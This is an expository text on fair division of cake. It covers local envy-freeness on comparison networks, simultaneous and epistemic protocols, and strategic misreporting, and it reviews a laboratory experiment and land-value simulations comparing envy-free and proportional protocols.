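Local envy-freeness alone doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum share. If nobody compares herself with Ada, giving Ada the whole cake is locally envy-free. *Thou Shalt Covet The Average Of Thy Neighbors' Cakes* (Tucker-Foltz, 2021) gives an example showing that a connected network of mutual comparisons isn't enough to prevent this kind of unfairness. Ada and Cleo each compare themselves only with Ben. Ada values only the left quarter of the cake, Cleo only the right quarter, and Ben the whole cake evenly. Ada gets the stretch from 0 to 1/16, Ben the middle half, and Cleo everything else. Ada values her own share at 1/4, Ben's at nothing and Cleo's at 3/4, but the division is locally envy-free because she doesn't compare herself with Cleo.

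Dropping comparisons also does not necessarily allow more valuable divisions. Abebe and colleagues prove that on any connected network of n players in which neighbours compare shares with each other, local envy-freeness can reduce the total value that players place on their own shares by a factor of order √n. In their example, √n players each want a different stretch of cake and the rest value all of it evenly. Neighbours who value the cake evenly must get equal lengths, so giving a long share to a player who wants a particular stretch means giving long shares to a chain of her neighbours too.

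### Doing as well as the average neighbour

A weaker condition, local proportionality, requires that each player value her own share at least as much as the average of her neighbours' shares. If all players are neighbours, this is the same as ordinary proportionality. On other networks, neither local nor ordinary proportionality implies the other.

In Tucker-Foltz's example, suppose Ada gets the stretch from 0 to 1/12, Ben the stretch from 1/12 to 3/4, and Cleo the rest. Ada values her own share at 1/3, which satisfies proportionality. But her only neighbour is Ben, and she values his share at 2/3, so local proportionality fails. If she also compared herself with Cleo, whose share is worth nothing to her, the average value of her neighbours' shares would fall to 1/3, and local proportionality would hold for her. Adding a comparison can therefore make local proportionality easier to achieve,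 which never happens with local envy-freeness.

Tucker-Foltz proves that meeting the condition about averages can take order n² queries, as Procaccia had proved for envy-freeness. Proportionality takes only order n log n. In Tucker-Foltz's proof, every player answers as if she valued the cake evenly, so on a connected network all the shares must be equally long.

Suppose the parts of the cake that belong to Ben's neighbours are coloured red and the rest is white. If none of Ben's answers refers to a particular border between red and white, he might value a thin strip on the white side at nothing and the strip next to it on the red side at double the usual rate. His answers would be the same, but the average value he places on his neighbours' shares would rise above the value of his own. The protocol therefore has to ask Ben about every border, and each query covers at most two.

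The colouring is simple when everyone is Ben's neighbour. Everything outside his own share is red, so if he has a single interval there are at most two borders, and questions about his own share cover them. When only some of the players are his neighbours, their shares may be scattered among those of the other players. Tucker-Foltz uses a network in which nearly half the players each have a different random set of neighbours. No arrangement of the shares can give most of these players few borders, so many of them must answer a number of queries proportional to n, for a total of about n²/128. The number of queries can therefore rise even when no player has to compare her share with any particular person's, because she must still separate some people's cake from other people's.

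An envy-free division is locally proportional on every network, so Aziz and Mackenzie's 2016 protocol already achieved local proportionality, but with an enormous number of queries. *Cake Cutting on Graphs* (2019) gave a protocol for local proportionality that needs far fewer. Tucker-Foltz puts that protocol's upper bound at order 14ⁿ, which is nearly 300 billion for ten players before any constant factor. Aziz's envy-free protocol lowers this bound to order n⁶ log n.

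### All the answers at once

The players can also report separately, before hearing anything about the others. In *Simultaneous Cake Cutting* (Balkanski, Brânzei and colleagues, 2014), every player divides the cake into intervals and reports what each interval is worth to them. The protocol then chooses a division from these reports alone.

For a proportional division, each player marks off n intervals that she values at 1/n each, as in Cut Your Own Piece. Steinhaus left out a rule for assigning the pieces, but a left-to-right scan provides one. The player whose first mark comes earliest gets the cake up to that mark. Among the remaining players, the one whose second mark comes earliest gets the cake from there to her second mark, and so on.

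With Ada, Ben and Cleo's original measures, the marks are:

| | First mark | Second mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 7/9 |
| Cleo | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Ada has the earliest first mark, so she gets the stretch from 0 to 2/9. Cleo's second mark comes before Ben's, so she gets the stretch from 2/9 to 2/3, and Ben gets the rest. Cleo's share contains her entire middle interval because her first mark is further right than Ada's. For the same reason, every player gets at least one of their own intervals. Ada still envies Cleo, because she values Cleo's share at 1/2.

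This takes n reported values per player, and Balkanski and colleagues prove that fewer can't be enough. Suppose Ben reports values for only n−1 intervals, and each of the other n−1 players cares about a different one. Each of those players must get some of the interval she cares about. In every interval, all the value Ben sees may lie in the part that player gets, so his share may be worth nothing to him.

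This protocol reduces the number of rounds, not the total number of questions. Ten players make nine marks each, which would count as 90 cut queries in the Robertson–Webb model, compared with 58 for divide-and-conquer. But all ten can work at the same time, and nobody has to look at a piece created by another player's answer.

Envy-freeness is impossible under these rules for three or more players, however long the reports are. Suppose Ada values the cake evenly and reports the values of a million intervals. The other players might all share a measure that is almost even, with a little extra value on Ada's first interval. Balkanski and colleagues show that for some sizes of this extra value, any division that could satisfy everyone must cut through at least one of Ada's intervals. Her report gives only the interval's total value, not how that value is spread within it. All of it may be in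 a part that goes to someone else, and Ada may then envy that person.

The Selfridge–Conway protocol takes fewer than 15 queries for three players because they value pieces that others have cut. Ada cuts the cake, Ben values her pieces and trims one if necessary, and Cleo values the pieces after the trimming. Even a million values reported in advance can't replace these answers. If Ada's reported values don't determine what a piece is worth to her, one more question would, but which question to ask depends on the other players' answers.

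Longer reports do reduce the possible envy. To keep it below ε, Balkanski and colleagues have each player report two sets of intervals:

- Coarse intervals, worth about ε/2 each. All the players' coarse marks together divide the cake into at most 4n/ε small pieces, none worth more than ε/2 to anybody.
- Fine intervals, worth about ε²/(16n) each. These let the protocol estimate what every small piece is worth to every player.

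The protocol then hands out the small pieces as indivisible goods. The size of the pieces and the errors in the estimates each contribute at most ε/2 of envy. With ten players and a tolerance of a hundredth of the cake, each player has to report about 1.6 million fine intervals.

### Shares that players cannot see

In 2018, Haris Aziz and four co-authors proposed epistemic envy-freeness, a condition for players who don't know what the others received. A division meets it if each player can imagine some way of dividing the rest among the others that would leave her envying nobody. The imagined division may be quite unlike the real one and may differ from player to player.

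For a cake, this is the same as proportionality. Suppose Ada's share is worth s to her, so that the rest is worth 1 − s. The most favourable thing she can imagine is that the other n−1 players have equal shares by her measure, worth (1 − s)/(n − 1) each. She can always imagine this, because cake can be cut into parts of any value. She then envies nobody exactly when

s ≥ (1 − s)/(n − 1),

which simplifies to s ≥ 1/n. If s is smaller, the other shares are worth more than s on average, so at least one of them is worth more than hers however she imagines the division.

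Order n log n queries are therefore enough to achieve epistemic envy-freeness, and no player has to value anyone else's share. But epistemic envy-freeness guarantees nothing beyond proportionality. The allocation in the circle of ten players is epistemically envy-free, even though each player thinks the next has nine times as much as she does.

The equivalence depends on being able to cut the good anywhere. Suppose Ada has an item worth 4 to her, and two other players have items she values at 5 and 3. She has a third of the total value of 12, but she would envy whoever had the item worth 5, however the other players' items were redistributed. For indivisible goods, the condition is therefore stronger than proportionality. It can also be too strong to satisfy, so later work relaxes it. *Epistemic EFX Allocations Exist for Monotone Valuations* (2024), for example, proves that a version that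 disregards any single item in another player's bundle can always be satisfied if extra items never make a bundle worse.

The original proposal also covers players who can see some of the shares. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) describes it as letting a player imagine rearranging only what belongs to people outside her neighbourhood. For a cake, this means that Ada must not envy any neighbour, and that she must value the cake held by k strangers at no more than k times her own share. If she values her own share at s, she then values all n shares at no more than n × s in total, so her share is worth at least 1/n of the cake to her.

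The epistemic condition repairs the weakness of local envy-freeness. In the earlier example, Ada's share was worth 1/4 by her measure, Ben's nothing and Cleo's 3/4, but Ada couldn't see Cleo's share. If she knows there are only three players, she can work out that Cleo has the remaining 3/4, so the division fails the epistemic condition even though it is locally envy-free. The condition reduces to proportionality when nobody has neighbours and to full envy-freeness when all the players are neighbours.

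### Hiding part of a share

In *Fair Division through Information Withholding*, Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) show players the real allocation but hide a few items. Each player counts everything in her own bundle, but only the visible items in the others'. An allocation is envy-free up to k hidden goods if some set of k items can be hidden so that no player prefers the visible part of another bundle to her own bundle.

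With n players, there is always an allocation that is envy-free once n−1 items are hidden, at most one from each player's share. If the players are identical and only n−1 items are valuable, all n−1 must be hidden, because somebody gets nothing of value. Often, hiding far fewer is enough. Hosseini and colleagues generated random examples with 5 to 10 players and 5 to 20 items, in which each player wanted each item with probability 0.7. Hiding at most three items was enough even for the combinations of player and item numbers where none of the 100 examples had an envy-free allocation. Deciding whether hiding a given number of items can be enough is computationally hard (NP-complete), even when all players have the same values.

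The same idea can work on a cake. In the Last Diminisher example, Ada valued her own share at 1/3, Cleo's at 4/9 and Ben's at 2/9. If Cleo hides a strip of chocolate that Ada values at 1/9, Ada values the visible part of Cleo's share at 1/3, the same as her own, and sees no reason to envy Cleo.

Ada may notice that the visible shares add up to only 8/9. She could suppose that Ben has the missing strip, which would bring his share to 1/3 and still leave her envying nobody. This works only because her own share is worth 1/3. If it were worth less, she could work out that she must envy somebody, whoever had the strip. Hosseini and colleagues' definition doesn't rule out such small shares, because it gives hidden goods no value in other players' comparisons, so even an allocation that gives one player everything satisfies it if every good is hidden.

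### Whether unseen envy is a loss

Several of these authors argue that some envy need not count. Abebe and colleagues cite research, going back to the psychologist Leon Festinger, that finds people often compare themselves with their peers rather than with the whole population. Bei and colleagues note that in a large network most people don't know what strangers received, or even that they exist. They add that some institutions rank people on purpose, for example by giving more bandwidth to customers who pay more, and don't regard envy between ranks as unfair. *Maximin-Aware Allocations of Indivisible Chores with Symmetric and Asymmetric Agents* (2023) notes that privacy can also be a reason not to reveal shares. On this view, a protocol wastes the players' time if it asks thousands of queries to support comparisons that nobody will make.

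However, envy in this literature is defined by a player's measure rather than her feelings, so Ada envies Cleo whether or not she has seen Cleo's share. A guarantee that depends on Ada not knowing Cleo's share also ends once she learns it, which could happen through a new acquaintance or a published list of shares. Hosseini and colleagues themselves aim to minimize concealment, since an allocation that passes their test and hides nothing is envy-free.

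The circle of ten players gives a reason to care about unseen envy regardless of anyone's feelings, because they would all gain if each took the next one's share. Players who can't see the other shares feel no envy, but they can't discover this exchange either. When envy forms a cycle, hiding the shares therefore keeps players from getting cake they would value more. The Last Diminisher example offered no such exchange, so Ada misses no beneficial trade when Cleo's strip is concealed from her. Whether the concealment still wrongs her depends on whether fairness should be judged by how she would value every share or only by the comparisons she actually makes.

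## What happened when people and real data were put through both kinds of protocol

The guarantees so far assume that players answer truthfully, but real players may lie. The worst cases use tastes chosen to produce as much envy as possible, and real tastes may produce little envy under any protocol. A laboratory experiment and simulations on land values give some idea of how much these differences matter.

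### What a false answer can gain

Economists call a procedure strategy-proof if no player can ever do better by lying. This requirement is too strict for cake-cutting protocols. Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*, cite a theorem by Brânzei and Miltersen that any deterministic strategy-proof protocol lets one player dictate the division when there are two players, and leaves someone without cake when there are more.

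Lindner and Rothe's weaker sense of the term requires only that a cheat lose her own guarantee while everybody else keeps theirs. In an envy-free protocol, the guarantee is that a player will envy nobody, rather than that she will get 1/n. Because the definition covers only guarantees, a cheat may still gain by cheating.

Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2022), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, give an example for Selfridge–Conway, the envy-free protocol for three players. The cake has six strips, and Ben and Cleo have the same tastes:

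| | Strip 1 | Strip 2 | Strip 3 | Strip 4 | Strip 5 | Strip 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ben and Cleo | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

If Ada truthfully cuts three equal pieces of two strips each, Ben and Cleo also find them equal. Nobody trims anything, and everyone gets 1/3. But suppose Ada knows the others' tastes:

1. She makes strips 1 to 4 one piece, strip 5 another and strip 6 the last. They are worth 2/3, 0 and 1/3 to her, and 2/3, 1/3 and 0 to Ben and Cleo.
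2. Ben trims strips 1 and 2 off the large piece, which brings it down to 1/3 for him.
3. Cleo takes strip 5 and Ben takes the trimmed piece. Ada gets strip 6, which only she wants.
4. Cleo cuts the trimmings into three stretches that she and Ben value at 1/9 each. From left to right, Ada values them at 0, 1/9 and 2/9. Ben has no preference and happens to take the last. Ada takes the middle one.

Ada now has 4/9 instead of 1/3, but she values Ben's share at 5/9 and envies him. The protocol relies on an honest cut to prevent this. If she had cut honestly, the trimmed piece and the trimmings would together have been worth no more to her than her own piece. Because she did not, they are worth 2/3 to her and her own piece only 1/3.

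Ben and Cleo also end up with 4/9 each, and neither envies anyone. So the lie made all three better off by their own measures, but it made the liar envious.

It was also risky, because it relied on Ada knowing Ben's and Cleo's tastes. If they had shared hers, they would have taken the trimmed piece and strip 6, and still got 4/9 each. Ada would have been left with strip 5, which is worthless to her, and trimmings worth 1/9.

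In *It's Not All Black and White*, Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) score protocols by this need for knowledge. The score is the smallest number of other players whose answers a player must know before she has a lie that might help her and can't hurt her, or n if no such lie exists. Cut-and-choose scores 1 out of 2. A cutter who knows nothing about the chooser risks getting the smaller part whenever she cuts unevenly, but if she knows his halfway point, she can cut unevenly without that risk.

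Some protocols give players that knowledge. In Last Diminisher, each player sees the piece on offer before deciding whether to trim it. Suppose there are two players, Ada has cut at 0.5, and Ben's honest trim would be to 0.2. He can instead trim to just short of 0.5 and keep the extra cake without risk. Ortega and Segal-Halevi recommend a version called leftmost leaves, in which all the players mark the cake simultaneously and the player with the leftmost mark takes the cake up to that mark. They call a lie obvious if it improves the best or the worst outcome a player could get. Leftmost leaves has no obvious lies, but Last Diminisher and cut-and-choose do.

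### The laboratory experiment

Kyropoulou and colleagues ran their experiment in two versions. In the 2018 version at Essex, 133 subjects divided cakes with computer players that always answered truthfully, though the subjects didn't know this. In the 2019 version in Mannheim and Heidelberg, 114 subjects divided cakes with one another. Most were undergraduates.

The cake was a line on a screen, with the parts a subject wanted marked in green and worth 120 points in total. Points were converted to money, and a subject could leave with 5 to 29 pounds or euros. The instructions suggested truthful cuts, but added that other cuts might earn more or less. Subjects played each protocol seven times, with the same opponents and tastes each time, and after every round they saw what each share was worth to them. In the last two rounds they also saw their opponents' tastes.

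The relevant comparison is the three-player one, between the envy-free Selfridge–Conway protocol and two that are only proportional, Last Diminisher and leftmost leaves. The experiment had no envy-free protocol for four players because the known ones took over 100 queries.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which envy arose, where a case is one subject in one round:

| Protocol | Players | Essex, against computers | Germany, against people |
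|---|---|---|---|
| Selfridge–Conway | 3 | 29 | 16 |
| Last Diminisher | 3 | 49 | 19 |
| Leftmost leaves | 3 | 64 | 24 |
| Cut-and-choose | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Cut halfway between two marks | 2 | 18 | 24 |
| Leftmost leaves | 2 | – | 12 |
| Last Diminisher | 4 | 55 | – |
| Leftmost leaves | 4 | 77 | – |
| Even–Paz | 4 | 93 | – |

The Essex figures are mostly higher because the subject there always cut first in turn-taking protocols, and first cutters are more prone to envy. Even–Paz did worst. It limits how many people each player can envy, but all four players can still envy somebody.

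With three players at Essex, Selfridge–Conway produced 28 percentage points less envy than the two proportional protocols. In Germany it produced 5 points less, a difference that is statistically significant if the subjects are treated as independent (p = 0.04), but not if one allows for people in the same session influencing one another (p = 0.12).

The German results look weaker still round by round:

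| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfridge–Conway | 23 | 25 | 22 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Last Diminisher | 34 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 16 | 9 |

Selfridge–Conway had less envy than Last Diminisher in only two of the seven rounds, so the experiment found no clear advantage for it among people with a little practice. (The paper reports 16% envy overall for Selfridge–Conway, but the seven figures average nearly 18%.) Envy under Leftmost leaves stayed at about 25% for the first five rounds.

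It is not known whether the subjects felt fairly treated. Kyropoulou and colleagues asked them to rate the protocols but did not analyse the answers, in case subjects had said what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear. That was a reasonable worry, because subjects at Essex saw Selfridge–Conway labelled "Super Fair" on screen, though the name was changed to "Double Knife" in Germany.

### Lying, and learning to lie

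Subjects misreported in at least 40% of cases under every protocol, and in up to 85% under some. They reported honestly more often in Selfridge–Conway than in the three-player proportional protocols, by 17 percentage points at Essex and 29 in Germany. Part of the German difference may arise because one of the three players in Selfridge–Conway begins by choosing a piece and has little reason to choose badly. Kyropoulou and colleagues also suspect that simple protocols are easier to manipulate.

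At Essex, 32% of lies in three-player protocols and 56% in four-player protocols earned the liar less than the 1/n she could have had by telling the truth. In cut-and-choose, only 24% of the Essex cutters and 30% of the German ones avoided cuts that were certain to be worse than another they could have made. A typical mistake was to respond to an opponent taking the right-hand piece by cutting further left next time, which can only shrink the piece the cutter keeps if the opponent takes the right-hand piece again.

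Envy became less common over the rounds even though misreporting became more common. Once subjects could see their opponents' tastes, envy in Selfridge–Conway fell from 30% to 24% at Essex and from 18% to 12% in Germany. In Last Diminisher it fell from 51% to 42% at Essex and from 21% to 13% in Germany. Kyropoulou and colleagues attribute most of the earlier envy to subjects trying out cuts to see how the others would respond. A successful lie also gives the liar more of what she wants and leaves less for her to envy. In leftmost leaves with three players, however, envy at Essex rose from 62% to 71% once subjects could see their opponents' tastes.

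### Other reasons for the difference in envy

The gap between Selfridge–Conway and the proportional protocols does not necessarily arise because only Selfridge–Conway asks players to compare shares. All three two-player protocols rule out envy when players are truthful, yet in Germany they produced envy in 4%, 12% and 24% of cases. Differences that large can evidently arise from how people handle the protocols, even when the protocols offer the same guarantee.

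Kyropoulou and colleagues also gave each protocol its own set of tastes, the same for every group of subjects, and those for Selfridge–Conway conflicted more. If every stretch of cake went to somebody who wanted it, the three players would average 80 points each with the Selfridge–Conway tastes, 93 with those for Last Diminisher and 107 with those for leftmost leaves. A player with 60 points or more has at least half the cake by her own measure and can't envy anyone. The difference in tastes therefore probably made the proportional protocols look better than they would have if every protocol had used the same tastes.

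The advice on the screen worked in the opposite direction. For Last Diminisher with three players, it suggested cutting at 40 points in every stage, a third of the whole cake, rather than at an equal share of what remained. Suppose all three players are truthful and have the tastes listed in the paper. The second player leaves first, with a piece that the first cutter values at 20 points, so she values the rest at 100. If she follows the advice and cuts at 40, the last player gets cake that she values at 60, and she envies him. She would envy nobody if she cut at 50 instead. That target would have prevented the envy with the same questions, so the missing comparison did not cause it.

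At Essex, Selfridge–Conway also always came last, after the subjects had practised on every other protocol. The German version, which had the small gap, used a random order. A cleaner test would run both kinds of protocol on the same cakes, with the same tastes and in random order.

### Simulations on real land values

Shtechman, Gonen and Segal-HaLevi (2021), in *Fair cake-cutting algorithms with real land-value data*, simulated dividing New Zealand, Israel and Tel Aviv among 4 to 128 computer players. They based land values on estimated forestry profits for New Zealand and on apartment prices for Israel and Tel Aviv. They gave each player these values plus random variation, which was either spread evenly or centred on a spot that the player particularly liked.

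Shtechman and colleagues simulated Even–Paz and Last Diminisher, adapted to give everyone a rectangle, and compared the results with two common ways of dividing land. One is to sell the land and split the money, which leaves no envy. The other is to have an assessor draw plots of equal market value without consulting the players.

They measured envy as the largest ratio of the value any player gave another's plot to the value she gave her own, with 1 meaning no envy. They tested 128 players on the New Zealand map. When the variation in players' values was evenly spread, the best version of Even–Paz did 4% worse than a sale and 3.5% better than the assessor. When players had favourite spots, it did 20% worse than a sale and 38% better than the assessor. Proportionality alone would have allowed a ratio as high as 127.

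No envy-free protocol was tested, but with truthful players it would have scored exactly 1 on this measure. The excess over a sale therefore shows how much envy remained in the worst-off pair because players did not value one another's shares. It was modest on these maps, probably because everyone's tastes came from the same land values, so no plot could be precious to one player and nearly worthless to another. The known envy-free protocols could have removed this envy, but they may give each person many scattered pieces, and a landowner usually wants a single plot.

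The worst envy was about as large under Last Diminisher as under Even–Paz, even though, for 128 players, Last Diminisher guarantees that 8,130 of the 16,256 relations between players are envy-free and Even–Paz guarantees only 896. Shtechman and colleagues didn't count the envious pairs, so Last Diminisher may well have had fewer of them.

They also tested lying in Even–Paz. One player at a time knew how all the others would answer in the current round and chose her best cut for that round, while the others stayed truthful. Her average gain was at most about 2.2%. The largest gain in any run was 15.5%. It came under a rule for choosing the direction of the cuts that left 29% of the liars worse off than if they had told the truth. But Kyropoulou and colleagues prove that under every protocol they tested, there are tastes for which a player gets 1/n by telling the truth and everything she wants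 by lying. They chose the tastes in their experiment so that lying could bring large gains, so their results are better evidence of how readily people lie than of how much they would usually gain by it.
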